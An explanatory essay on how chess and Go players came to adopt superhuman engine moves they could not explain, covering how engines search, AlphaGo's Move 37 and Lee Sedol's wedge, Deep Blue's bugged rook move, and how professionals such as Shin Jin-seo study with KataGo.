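# How chess and Go players came to adopt superhuman engine moves they could not explain

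## What does a game engine tell a player, and what does it leave out?

Computer programs now play chess and Go far better than any human. These programs, called engines, evaluate a position and recommend a move. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go engine from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. The following year its successor AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and defeated Stockfish, the 2016 champion among chess engines. Professionals in both games now routinely study with engines, and they often play unexplained moves, which they accept as good because an engine recommends them but can't say why they are good. How reasonable this is depends largely on what information an engine gives, which is less than newcomers tend to assume.

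### The two games

Chess players move pieces with different powers on a board of 64 squares. The aim is checkmate, an attack on the opposing king that the opponent cannot stop. Many games end in a draw, and experts generally believe perfect play by both sides would lead to one.

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player who completely surrounds enemy stones removes them from the board. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), which introduced the engine KataGo, explains that players score one point at the end of the game for each intersection they occupy or surround, and that the second player receives a bonus, called komi, of typically 7.5 points. The half point prevents a tie.

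The opening is the first phase of a game, before the two sides have fully engaged. Chess players learn openings by name and memorise them many moves deep. In Go, the opening is largely a contest over the corners, where players rely on joseki, established sequences that they regard as fair to both sides.

In principle, every chess or Go position has a fixed result under perfect play, and a good move is one that preserves that result. Nobody can compute the result in general, except in chess with very few pieces left, where databases called tablebases hold the proven outcome and the best moves. In all other positions, a good move is in practice one that leaves the best chances against strong replies, and strong players can disagree for generations about which moves those are.

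Humans have mostly passed on their judgement of moves as rules. Baker and Fan (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, cite a Go proverb about how far from the edge to play. Stones on the fourth line bring influence, a hold over the surrounding area that may turn into points later; stones on the third line bring territory; stones on the second bring only defeat. The proverb is sometimes wrong, as AlphaGo later showed, but a student can apply it to a position that no teacher has set up.

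### From position to move

An engine can't examine every continuation, since Go alone has about 10<sup>170</sup> possible board configurations, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page. It has to pick out the few moves worth examining and estimate who is winning without playing the game to its end. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo as using one neural network, a large adjustable formula that learns from examples, for each task. Given a position, the policy network assigns every legal move a probability, which is high for moves that are likely to be good, and the value network estimates who will win. Later engines such as AlphaZero and KataGo merge the two into one network with two outputs.

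The engine recommends a move by combining both outputs with tree search, which examines possible continuations in small steps called playouts. Each playout starts from the position on the board, follows moves through the continuations already examined, and stops at the first new position it reaches. The network evaluates that position, and the search includes the result in the running average for each move along the path.

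The rule for which move to follow decides where the effort goes. In KataGo, Wu has each playout choose the move *c* with the highest value of

$$V(c) + 1.1 \times P(c) \times \frac{\sqrt{\text{total playouts so far}}}{1 + N(c)}$$

where *V(c)* is the average evaluation of the positions found beyond the move, *P(c)* is the policy network's probability for it, and *N(c)* is the number of playouts it has already received. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the policy network proposed and the search has so far neglected, and it shrinks as the visits mount up.

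Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 playouts have gone to three moves, and treat *V* as the chance of winning. Move A has a policy probability of 0.60, 69 visits and an average *V* of 0.50. Move B has a probability of 0.35, 27 visits and an average of 0.46. Move C has a probability of only 0.05 and 4 visits, but an average of 0.55. The formula gives 0.59 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.66 for C, so the next playout goes to C. If all three averages held, C would be the most visited move by about the thousandth playout. In this way, an engine can choose a move that its policy network rated as improbable. Google DeepMind gives odds of 1 in 10,000 for Move 37, AlphaGo's most famous move against Lee.

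When the time is up, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. The highest average would be a worse guide, because one bad estimate may inflate the average of a move with only four visits. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) point out in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that averaging over a large number of positions tends to cancel out such errors.

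### Where the knowledge comes from

DeepMind first trained AlphaGo on thousands of games by human experts and only then had it play against versions of itself. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist had found workable rules of thumb for Go, so programmers had to get that knowledge from data.

In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, starting with random moves and improving through self-play alone. AlphaZero applied the method to chess and to shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero the rules and essentially nothing else. After each self-play game, the training procedure adjusted the network to bring its predicted result closer to the actual result, and its move probabilities closer to the share of visits each move had received in the search. The improved network then played the next games. AlphaZero played 44 million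 games of chess this way in nine hours, on thousands of specialised processors, and overtook Stockfish after four hours.

Those two errors determine what the network can output. Training rewards it for correctly predicting the result of the game and which moves the search will concentrate on. Training never rewards giving a reason for a move, so no part of the network is trained to produce one. Still, what AlphaZero found was partly familiar to human players. It independently discovered each of the 12 most popular human openings and played them often during training.

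DeepMind did not release these engines, so other people followed the published method to build the versions that players have at home. Volunteers built Leela Zero for Go and Leela Chess Zero for chess. Wu then reduced the computation that training required. His engine, KataGo, took 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors to surpass the final model of a Facebook replication that had used 2,000 for about two weeks. He also had the network predict the final score and the owner of each point on the board, as well as the winner.

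The 2016 version of Stockfish evaluated a position by adding up weighted features that humans had defined, such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety. It searched by minimax, which scores a move by the result it leads to if both sides then play their best replies. It relied on speed, examining 70 million positions a second to AlphaZero's 80,000. In a 100-game match against AlphaZero at a minute a move, Stockfish drew 72 games, lost 28 and won none.

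That older evaluation was a plain sum, so players could look up how much of a score came from king safety and how much from the pawns. They lost that breakdown as Stockfish's developers added a neural network in 2020 and then removed the handcrafted evaluation in Stockfish 16.1, in 2024. The engine still searches quickly and discards most moves along the way; at a depth of 50 half-moves it searches on average about 1.5 moves per turn, out of the 20 to 40 usually available. Its evaluation of positions now owes much to engines that learned by self-play. The developers of Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions after rescoring them all with a Leela network.

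### How far ahead the engines are

In chess, the gap in strength between engines and humans has become hard to measure. Playing strength is usually measured by Elo rating, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score of a match between them. Placing an engine on the human scale would require a human to get at least a few draws and wins against it, so the Stockfish FAQ describes the task as almost impossible. In 2020 the developers of Stockfish 11 estimated that, on an ordinary four-core processor, it could play the human champion on equal terms even if the champion had a thousand times as much thinking time. The engine has grown stronger since, and according to the release notes for Stockfish 18, from 2026, it beats any human even on old or low-end hardware.

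Go offers a better measure of the gap between humans and engines, because the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, called handicap stones. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with two handicap stones, a head start of roughly 18.5 points. International Business Times Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reported during the series that he had never beaten a similarly strong engine in practice with that handicap. Afterwards he would not claim that he could do it consistently. KataGo also had only 20 seconds per move while Shin had five hours, so two stones probably understates the gap. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reported that some analysts had put it as high as six stones. That looks too high after Shin's win, at least under those time limits.

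### What appears on the screen

A player who opens a position in an engine program sees a short list of candidate moves with numbers beside them. The invented display below is from a game of Go in which Black is about to play the fifth move. Black has a stone in each right-hand corner, and White has one in each left-hand corner. Letters and numbers name the points of the grid.

| Move | Visits | Black's win-rate estimate | Expected margin for Black | Principal variation |
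|---|---|---|---|---|
| C17 | 6,100 | 47.8% | −0.4 points | C17, C16, D17 … |
| F17 | 1,450 | 47.1% | −0.5 points | F17, C14, D18 … |
| O3 | 220 | 45.2% | −0.8 points | O3, R17, Q17 … |
| K10 | 12 | 38.2% | −2.3 points | K10, Q14, O3 … |

C17 is listed first because the search spent most of its visits there. The win-rate estimate is the side to move's chance of winning if both players then play as the engine would. Black is slightly below 50 per cent even after the best move because White has the komi. The principal variation is the predicted line of best play for both sides: Black plays C17, White answers at C16, Black continues at D17, and the line runs for perhaps a dozen more moves. A player who had been considering K10, the exact centre of the board, learns that it would lower Black's estimated win rate by almost ten percentage points. The estimates for C17 and F17 differ by only 0.7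 points.

The engine's forecast is for play like its own, because the network learned from games between copies of itself. A person who follows the recommended move has to play the rest of the game at a human level. Broadcast displays gave Shin a 99 per cent chance of winning at the start of his games against KataGo, and he lost the first of them. A gap of 0.7 points between two moves may matter in a game between engines, but a human can learn very little from it about which move is easier to play well.

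Chess displays look much the same, except that many of them give the score in pawns. A score of +1.0 once meant an advantage comparable to one extra pawn. The Stockfish developers have since redefined it to mean a 50 per cent chance of winning against an equally strong engine, with nearly all the other games drawn, while 0.0 means an almost certain draw. They based these figures on games Stockfish played against itself at about a minute a game. Other programs convert the score differently. In a forum thread titled *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, a user of Lichess, a free chess website, asked why the site's formula disagreed with Stockfish's. Lichess's formula converts +1.0 to about 59 per cent, while Stockfish's own figures imply an expected score of about 75 per cent for the same evaluation, counting a draw as half a win.

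### What is missing

C17 in the invented display is a real move, the early 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters a corner the opponent has already claimed. Textbooks had long discouraged it in the opening because the standard continuation gave the opponent too much influence on the outside, but AlphaGo played it. Baker and Fan explain that AlphaGo's innovation was to leave out some exchanges from the textbook sequence, so that the invader takes the corner, gives up only moderate influence and can still escape or finish the sequence later.

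That reason is useful, but no engine displays anything like it. Baker and Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 in 2015, worked it out by looking at the moves. Their explanation is probably sound, but AlphaGo could not confirm or reject it. Chess engines don't give reasons either. Stockfish returns evaluations and a best move, and websites use the engine's numbers to add labels such as "blunder" or "brilliant".

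The principal variation shows many moves ahead without the purpose that would make them a plan. A chess player who intends to attack on the kingside can adapt when the opponent defends in an unexpected way, but a list of moves stops applying at the first deviation, and the player has to run the engine again.

An engine also leaves out general principles, and a student who guesses at them from AlphaGo's games can go badly wrong. In one game that Baker and Fan discuss, AlphaGo let its opponent take three corners and relied on influence across the whole board. In another, it crawled along the second line for six stones, which the proverb forbids. This gave its opponent both strength and influence in return for four points of territory, but it kept the white stones apart, which was the reason for the crawl. A student might conclude from the first game that influence is worth a lot, and from the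 second that it is worth little. Baker and Fan write that the value of influence depends entirely on context. This is surely true, but the student still has to work out which features of the context made the difference.

### Three states of knowledge

A player might know three separate things about a recommended move: that it is best, what happens after it, and why it is good.

The engine's display gives a player knowledge, or at least very strong evidence, that a move is best. In a tablebase, the result is proven rather than estimated, but a player who looks up the winning move in a seven-piece position may still not understand why it wins.

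A player can see what is likely to happen after a move by studying the principal variation, the line the engine considers best for both sides. The player can also enter different replies and see how the engine refutes them, until the likely ones are familiar. Sometimes this fully explains the move. If leaving a knight where it is loses the queen three moves later, those three moves are the reason to move it. The method explains less in quiet positions, which make up much of the opening in Go. There the line may run for 15 moves and end in a position that looks about level, with its own evaluation. A player who wanted to know why the first position was worth 47.8 per cent still needs an explanation of the evaluation at the end of the line.

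Knowing why a move is good means knowing which features of the position make it good, and the natural test is to change those features. Someone who understands the early 3-3 invasion should be able to say whether it still works when a nearby white stone is one line further away, and should recognise the chance for it in a game that no engine has analysed. A player who has only memorised a line can do neither. Players may still be able to learn the reasons behind an engine's moves. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted new concepts from AlphaZero and found that four top grandmasters improved at solving positions that embodied them. But extracting those concepts required a new research method.

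## Could experts tell a brilliant machine move from a mistake?

Players today can check a strange move with an engine. In March 2016 nobody outside DeepMind had an engine strong enough for that, so the people watching AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol had to judge its moves themselves. Many expected mistakes. After studying the games AlphaGo won against Fan Hui the previous October, professionals gave it only a 5 to 10 per cent chance in each game against Lee, according to the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, an interview with Chris Maddison of the AlphaGo team. AlphaGo then won the first game.

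### Move 37

AlphaGo played Black in game 2, on 10 March. Lee had a white stone at Q11, on the fourth line from the right-hand edge. AlphaGo played move 37 at P10, diagonally adjacent to Lee's stone and one line nearer the centre. Go players call this a shoulder hit. It presses the opponent's stone towards the edge, so the opponent gains territory along the edge while the attacker gains influence towards the centre.

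Players normally make this trade from the fourth line against a stone on the third. AlphaGo made it from the fifth, so Lee could expect a strip of territory one line wider than usual, which was too much to give away by traditional standards. Fan later said in an exhibition text on Google Arts & Culture that the move went against all conventional teaching and that no experienced human would have played it.

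Michael Redmond, an American professional ranked 9-dan, the top rank, and Chris Garlock of the American Go Association commentated on DeepMind's English broadcast. One called the move very strange, and the other said he had thought it was a mistake. One also checked his screens in case the stone was in the wrong place, since Aja Huang of DeepMind was placing AlphaGo's stones on the real board and could have misplaced one.

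First reactions elsewhere seem to have been similar. On the match's tenth anniversary, the Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun recalled that people had at first thought the move was a mistake by AlphaGo. A user in *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a forum thread opened by emeraldemon, had seen comments that Gu Li and other Chinese professionals laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves, but this is hearsay, and the user wasn't sure it was the same move. Another user was more open to the move, pointing out that the professional Takemiya had played comparable moves from as far out as the sixth line and would probably approve.

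Much of the move's fame comes from the figure of 1 in 10,000, which Google, DeepMind's owner, presented as the chance that a human would play the move. The figure describes human habits and doesn't measure how good the move was. It evidently came from the policy network, and a network trained on expert games will give a low probability to any move that experts avoid, including terrible ones. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, made much the same point in the exhibition text, saying that anybody can play an original move by playing at random, but a move is creative only if it also works.

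It took hours to see whether this move had worked. Lee thought for nearly 15 minutes and then answered at P11, defending the area above. According to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, an essay on the match, Lee had passed up Q10, the move along the fourth line, and in the closing phase AlphaGo forced him back to the second line there. Lee lost most of the territory that had seemed too much for AlphaGo to give up.

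Meanwhile, the professionals could not tell who was winning. The American Go E-Journal reported that AlphaGo's own estimate favoured it from about the midway point. The British Go Association's report on all five games, *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, says Hassabis told the press conference that his team had still not felt very confident, because the commentators kept changing their minds. It also records that Lee resigned when he was more than ten points behind. Lee said he was speechless and had not felt ahead at any time.

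The move became famous because AlphaGo won the game, but one result is weak evidence about the quality of one move out of more than 200. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* denies that P10 won the game, citing an expert commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches afterwards. In remarks collected by Hassabis (2016) in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, the Korean 9-dan Yoo Changhyuk blamed the loss on Lee's mistakes in overtime. Hassabis has since called the move decisive, and Lee came to admire it. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that he had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities until he saw the move, which convinced him that AlphaGo was creative.

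### Move 78 and AlphaGo's reply

By game 4, on Sunday 13 March, AlphaGo had won three games in a row, and its odd-looking moves had usually turned out to be merely unusual, according to Business Insider's *Humanity's best Go player finally beat Google's DeepMind computer*. Experts therefore had good reason to reverse their initial expectations, and a commentator who had called one of those moves a mistake on Thursday might well have been reluctant to criticize another on Sunday.

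Lee had White this time. AlphaGo had staked out a large area in the centre, and with move 78 Lee played a wedge at L11, pushing a stone in between two of AlphaGo's. AlphaGo replied at K10. Lee's stones in the centre eventually broke out, AlphaGo's position collapsed, and it resigned after 180 moves.

Reports from the day describe commentators wondering whether AlphaGo's baffling moves were errors or ideas that would prove useful later, and the commentators do not seem to have decided. Hassabis settled the question in tweets during the game, writing that AlphaGo had made a mistake at move 79 but had realised this only around move 87. He explained that by "realisation" he meant the output of the value network. WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes the figures: the network put AlphaGo's chances at around 70 per cent at move 79, and the estimate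 "dived" at move 87.

The engine's confidence would also have been a poor guide. In game 2, AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning was high while the professionals were unsure, and the estimate was right. In game 4, it stayed high for eight moves after a losing error, so a commentator who trusted it would have been misled.

A human opponent's behavior can also offer clues, since someone in trouble tends to stop and think, and may look unhappy. AlphaGo took its usual minute or so to answer the wedge. One user in the thread that emeraldemon opened reported that a few professionals found Huang distracting, because his apparent excitement as he put down a stone had nothing to do with how good the move was.

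It's plausible that AlphaGo went wrong because it had barely examined Lee's wedge before he played it, and then had only a minute to catch up. AlphaGo had estimated the wedge's probability at 1 in 10,000, the same as move 37's, and little of a search goes to such moves. KataGo's rule for directing playouts resembles AlphaGo's. Under that rule, a move with that probability and no visits gets a bonus of only about 0.035 after 100,000 playouts, on a scale where 1 is a certain win.

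One user proposed roughly this explanation in the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (apetresc, 2016). Another replied that thinking longer at move 79 would probably not have helped. This user reasoned that if AlphaGo's evaluation was still wrong several moves later, with the critical position much closer, the refutation must have been too deep to find in a little extra time. The second argument seems stronger to me only as an account of move 79 itself, since a neglected move and a faulty evaluation could easily have made each other worse.

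The value network's output showed within minutes that something was wrong, but not why. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that members of DeepMind's team went over the game with Redmond that night and again at breakfast, and were still trying to understand the error when the article was written the next day. Hassabis said they would work out the cause back in London. Maddison told the University of Toronto that it was hard to tell which weakness had led to the loss, and that the team would spend the next few weeks looking through the games.

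AlphaGo's late moves in the same game were strange for a different reason. The British Go Association describes them as apparent attempts to test Lee that only lost points. AlphaGo chose moves to maximise its probability of winning, whatever the margin. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* gives the example of it choosing a 90 per cent chance of winning by two stones over an 85 per cent chance of winning by 50. Such an engine does not try to keep a defeat small. Once it is far behind, it may play moves that work only if the opponent blunders, and these look much like a malfunction to a spectator.

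Experts also had trouble judging Lee's move, whose success made it look sounder than it was. Professionals named it "God's Touch", and Redmond called it brilliant that day, but by the next day he had gone through the variations and concluded that it didn't work. Solomon, a strong amateur in the thread about the wedge, argued that AlphaGo should have answered at L10, directly below Lee's stone, which would have left Lee worse off. He still thought the wedge was Lee's best move because it set the hardest problem. According to another user, the professional commentator An Younggil said he had not seen L10 while watching.

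### The dead stones in game 5

Two days later AlphaGo, now playing White, lost a group of stones in a corner fight. Redmond thought it had made a mistake similar to the one in game 4, though he estimated the loss at only about five points. After AlphaGo won, Hassabis wrote that the move had looked like a mistake but could have been a creative and effective new one.

Fan later studied AlphaGo's data from the game. In *Challenge Match*, his commentary for DeepMind, he asks whether the exchange of moves 58 and 59, after which the white group died, was another critical blunder. He concludes that AlphaGo was not confused the way it had been in game 4, because its win rate had barely changed.

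That argument is weaker than it looks, because AlphaGo's win rate also failed to drop at its losing move in game 4. Fan has better evidence from the position on the board. At move 60, AlphaGo started an attack that Black could have refuted earlier. That refutation no longer worked, because White could now revive the dead stones in the critical line. A professional can check this by playing out the moves. By move 68, AlphaGo had sealed Black into the corner, and its estimated chance of winning had passed 70 per cent.

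Even so, the exchange may still have been a bad one. Fan calls it foolish by the human standard of looking for the best move, and he suspects that AlphaGo missed a chance to decide the game. But a professional who cares about losing five points can reject a move that an engine built only to win would play, even if neither has miscalculated.

Lee may have hurt his position by reading too much into the apparent blunder. At move 79 he chose safety over extending into the centre. Fan thinks Lee would have extended nine times out of ten, and blames the sense of superiority his unexpected gains gave him. Lee resigned after 280 moves, about two and a half points behind.

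### A second engine's opinion

*Stonefight at the Goke Corral* asked soon after the match who, other than AlphaGo itself, could check the human commentators' opinions. Once strong engines became public, players could check them with those. AI Sensei, a website for reviewing Go games, ran game 2 through KataGo. The site's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same shoulder hit.

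AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) found that KataGo would have stayed comfortably ahead after Lee's wedge at move 78. This agrees with what Redmond had worked out in a day.

These brief notes don't give the size of the search or the estimates for other moves. KataGo also learned through self-play, so it could share some of AlphaGo's errors. But it was trained separately, and its agreement on move 37 almost four years later is better evidence for the move than AlphaGo's win, which also depended on the rest of the game.

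### Deep Blue's rook move

In an older story from chess, a human took a machine's mistake for insight. In May 1997 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, played a six-game rematch against IBM's Deep Blue, which he had beaten the year before. Kasparov won game 1 in 45 moves. On move 44, in a hopeless position, Deep Blue made a rook move with no visible purpose.

Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, said a bug caused the move. Deep Blue had been calculating a move that would have prolonged the game as long as possible, but at the last second it switched to a random and very bad one. Campbell explained this to the journalist Nate Silver for *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) and again in Foo's radio story *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (2014). The engineers thought they had already fixed the bug, according to *Glitch may have helped supercomputer beat chess champ in historic match*.

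Campbell was in a position to know about the bug, and nobody in these accounts disputes it. The move's effect on Kasparov is much less certain. In Silver's version, which Boyd retells in a University of Houston broadcast, Kasparov took the counterintuitive move as a sign of superior intelligence, and it shook his confidence for the rest of the match. Campbell told Foo he had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for its logic. But he offered the effect on Kasparov's later play as a theory, and said he didn't know if it was true.

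Kasparov rejects the story. His longtime aide Mig Greengard told Foo that when he asked about the glitch, Kasparov called the idea ridiculous and said the move had no impact on him. A player has obvious reasons to deny that a random move unsettled him, so his denial isn't conclusive, but the story's supporters have no direct evidence against it.

Retellings have made the bug story look better supported by mixing up two games. According to Greengard, the real shock came in game 2, when Kasparov set a trap that computers normally fell into and Deep Blue avoided it with a very strong move. TIME attributes the surprising, un-machine-like move that upset Kasparov to the bug. Finley, writing for Wired, illustrates the bug story with grandmaster Yasser Seirawan's praise for an "incredibly refined move" that defended while ahead. But Deep Blue was losing when it made the random move in game 1, so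 Seirawan can't have been describing that move. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* says that IBM had fixed the bug before the second game.

IBM's engineers understood the rook move within a day or so, while Kasparov had to guess. He asked for the computer's logs, but IBM released them only after it had dismantled the machine. Campbell's explanation became widely known 15 years after the match.

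People could identify one misjudgement in game 2 much sooner. After its strong move, Deep Blue made a weak one that gave Kasparov a way to draw, but he missed it and resigned. Campbell and Greengard disagree about the bug, but both say this happened because Kasparov assumed the computer would not have allowed a draw. His fans found the drawing line that night, and they could check it move by move without logs or a stronger engine.

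## How did professionals study moves they did not understand?

Kasparov's fans moved the pieces around until they found the draw he had missed. Go players could study AlphaGo's moves the same way in 2016, but they had to supply the replies themselves, and they were much weaker than AlphaGo. Over the next three years they got more of AlphaGo's games and then engines of their own, so they could test any move against superhuman replies.

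### From game records to home engines

For most of 2016, professionals had little to study beyond the records of AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. Some were alarmed. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *신공지능* quotes the Korean professional Kim Hyo-jung wondering whether she had to learn Go all over again.

Professionals gained much more material to study between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017, when an unknown player using the account names Magister and Master won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals. Fortune (2017) listed Ke Jie, the reigning world champion, among the defeated players. The unknown player was a new version of AlphaGo, which became known as Master.

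Sixty games were enough for professionals to see which strange moves AlphaGo played regularly. But the game records didn't include the moves AlphaGo rejected, or how narrowly it rejected them. And because the humans lost every game, the records couldn't show how well a strange move would work against the best replies.

DeepMind partly filled that second gap in May 2017. After AlphaGo beat Ke 3–0 in Wuzhen, China, DeepMind retired it from competition and published, ten a day, 50 games it had played against itself, in which both sides were superhuman. Google's *AlphaGo's next move* (2017) quotes Shi Yue, a world champion who saw some of them early, as saying they were "how I imagine games from far in the future". Gu Li, another world champion, said that players could learn many things from them. Both had only just seen the games, at DeepMind's own event, so their remarks are better evidence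 that the games astonished them than that they had learned from them.

DeepMind also promised a teaching tool. The version it released that December gave AlphaGo's win-rate estimates for about 6,000 openings drawn from 230,000 human games. Players could now compare AlphaGo's estimates for different moves, but only in positions that DeepMind had included.

Open engines removed this limit. With Leela Zero, and from February 2019 with KataGo, players could set up any position, including one from a game they had just lost. The American Go teacher Nate Morse, interviewed by Lantz in *Go Lives* in August 2026, says KataGo was immediately more useful for learning than earlier engines because it estimates the margin in points as well as the chance of winning. Human players judge a game by counting points, so if KataGo shows that a move loses three points, they can look for those points on the board.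 They can't do this with a drop of six percentage points in the chance of winning.

### The 3-3 invasion

The early 3-3 invasion is probably the best-known move that professionals took from AlphaGo. Players often claim a corner with a single stone on the 4-4 point, on the fourth line from both edges. The opponent can then invade at the 3-3 point, diagonally beneath the stone, and usually make a group there that the defender can't capture. This gives the invader the corner's territory, while the defender gets a wall of stones on the outside.

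This wall gives its owner the influence that textbooks warned about. Most of the board is empty early in the game, so the wall can help in every later fight nearby. Teachers therefore told students to invade only after other stones had made the wall less useful.

At first, the only engine evidence for the invasion was that AlphaGo kept playing it and winning. Home engines later gave the move a numerical score and often ranked it at or near the top.

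Baker and Fan explained in April 2017 that AlphaGo skipped some of the exchanges in the textbook sequence. Those exchanges make the invader's corner safer, but they also strengthen the defender's wall. So the teachers may have been right about the textbook sequence, but AlphaGo was playing a different one.

At least one professional had tried the move in an official game before this explanation appeared. That player may have worked out the reason independently, or may simply have trusted AlphaGo.

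Ke's opening against AlphaGo in Wuzhen also looked like imitation. He placed an early stone on the 3-3 point of an empty corner. Like the invasion, this move takes territory quickly, and Google described it as rare among human players and a favourite of AlphaGo's. Ke lost that game and the next two. One opening move can't explain three defeats, but copying AlphaGo's openings clearly did not give him the skill he needed for the rest of the game.

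### Other moves that players adopted

A second novelty came in the Magic Sword, a notoriously complicated family of joseki. In the usual line, one player gets the corner and the other gets the side. AlphaGo often let its opponent shut it in and took territory in exchange. Most players would not have considered this because it gives the opponent a powerful wall. According to Baker and Fan, AlphaGo's follow-up moves were played as if the wall were worth less than it looked, and the wall could even become a target if its owner didn't spend a move reinforcing it. Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's top professionals, played the line in a tournament and won.

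In both cases AlphaGo gave the opponent a wall that humans had overvalued, at least in those positions. It also departed from a sequence that players had treated as a unit. Morse thinks the second point was the more important lesson. He says people learned that a player can stop any pattern early if something elsewhere on the board matters more, although they had expected to copy the engines' new patterns. A player who starts several standard sequences, leaves them unfinished and returns to them in a different order can lead an opponent into standard replies that no longer fit.

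This is a real principle, and a human can state it without an engine. But players learn from it only that they may break off a joseki. They still have to decide when, which is harder.

Players also memorised new patterns. Koreans call the joseki that have appeared since AlphaGo "AI jeongseok" (*jeongseok* is Korean for joseki), and some are very long. In the second game of Shin Jin-seo's handicap match in July 2026, KataGo started one in which a single deviation can do serious damage. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that Shin followed it for more than 50 moves without error, by which point a quarter of the board was settled. Morse says Shin had memorised the answers from KataGo itself. He thinks KataGo steered towards complications that would have been very hard for someone seeing them for the first time, because its design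 doesn't account for an opponent who remembers the sequence.

Shin may well understand most of those 50 moves. But he could have played them correctly without understanding any, as long as KataGo followed the sequence he had memorised.

### Shin Jin-seo's change of mind

Shin now has a reputation as the professional who understands engines best, but he was not among the first to adopt their moves. He turned professional in 2012, aged 12, and learned from the games of older Korean champions, including Lee Sedol. In February 2026 he told Dong-A Ilbo that some players had embraced AI immediately after AlphaGo's match with Lee, but he had seen no reason to follow a way of playing he did not understand.

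He then lost several games to players who had studied engine games, and decided he had to learn from engines too. For the first two or three years, starting in 2018, he spent about 90 per cent of his study time on them. He compared the move he wanted to play with the engine's top recommendation, which the screen marks in blue and Koreans call the "blue spot". Then he tried to work out why the engine had recommended that move.

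Shin changed his mind because he lost, not because he was given an explanation. This seems a good reason. AlphaGo's victories showed that its moves worked when AlphaGo played the rest of the game, but Shin needed to know whether they also worked for humans, and his defeats suggested that they did. The evidence wasn't conclusive, since players who took up engines early may have been more diligent or improving anyway.

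Shin was recalling events from eight years earlier, and 90 per cent is surely a rough figure. In July 2026 he told Seoul Shinmun (*AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 ‘동행’이 답이다*, 2026) that he owed his success to having accepted AI when he was young. The two accounts are compatible, because he was only 17 or 18 in 2018, but the later one leaves out his initial resistance.

According to Live in the Future, a website relaying an MIT Technology Review article, Shin opens KataGo every morning, traces the blue spot that marks the engine's choice, and rearranges the stones to understand it. He has compared this to an ascetic practice. He also uses engines to analyse opponents and to find where he and humans in general tend to go wrong. His opponents can analyse him in the same way, so he prepares to be hard to predict. He told Seoul Shinmun that rest would probably once have been the best use of a spare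 day, but he now thinks preparing with an engine is more important.

Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* says professionals replicate the engine's suggestions instead of developing their own style. Shin partly agrees. He says top players have memorised most of the blue spots, but the ones who get results analyse the moves little by little and make them their own. Lee Chang-ho, one of the champions whose games Shin grew up studying, similarly advises players in Segye Ilbo (2026) to ask why the engine chose a move instead of simply following it.

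Shin also says that the blue spot is not always the answer. If one move in the middle of a game has a win rate of 50 per cent and another has 49, the difference hardly affects who wins between humans, so the player has to judge which move fits the game as a whole. Shin doesn't dispute the engine's evaluation, but he thinks personal style survives in such choices.

He has nevertheless changed his style a good deal. According to Asia Today, he said at an event in April 2026 that he used to be a fighting player and had tried to become more like the engines, but that nobody should abandon their own style. Part of the reason, he told Dong-A Ilbo, is that a player who takes big risks and falls behind now finds it much harder to recover than before AI. He expects players to follow the engine towards safe moves late in the game, when there are fewer options.

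### What chess players took from AlphaZero

Chess professionals had been using engines for years when AlphaZero appeared in 2017, so they were used to following engine recommendations. AlphaZero's surprised them because they differed from those of earlier engines. Google DeepMind (2026) points out that AlphaZero found new strategies even though people had already analysed chess extensively with the help of those engines.

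DeepMind published a selection of AlphaZero's games, which chess players could study as Go players had studied Master's. They could later test similar ideas on Leela Chess Zero. ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026) says that all modern chess engines are based on AlphaZero, though that overstates AlphaZero's influence on Stockfish.

AlphaZero was known especially for advancing its rook pawns, the pawns that start at the left and right edges of the board. Players traditionally hesitated to push these pawns early, because this can expose their own king and does little to control the centre. AlphaZero often pushed one until it stood beside the opponent's king. There the pawn takes away a square the king might need to escape, so the opponent may have to worry about checkmate for the rest of the game.

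AlphaZero was also known for long-term sacrifices. In an ordinary sacrifice, a player gives up a piece and expects to win it back or deliver checkmate within several moves, so anyone can check the idea by calculating those moves. AlphaZero gave up material for pieces that remained more active for dozens of moves. No short line proves that such a sacrifice works. A player who copies one has to rely on the engine's evaluation or on intuition built by studying many similar positions.

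Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, is the most famous example of AlphaZero's influence, but there is little evidence of what he learned from it. The Slovenian newspaper Delo's *Ko umetna inteligenca postane znanstvenik* says he is believed to have improved greatly by studying AlphaZero's games, and mentions rook-pawn attacks and bringing the rooks into play early. According to the article, Carlsen learned to aim for active play without reconstructing the logic that led AlphaZero to it.

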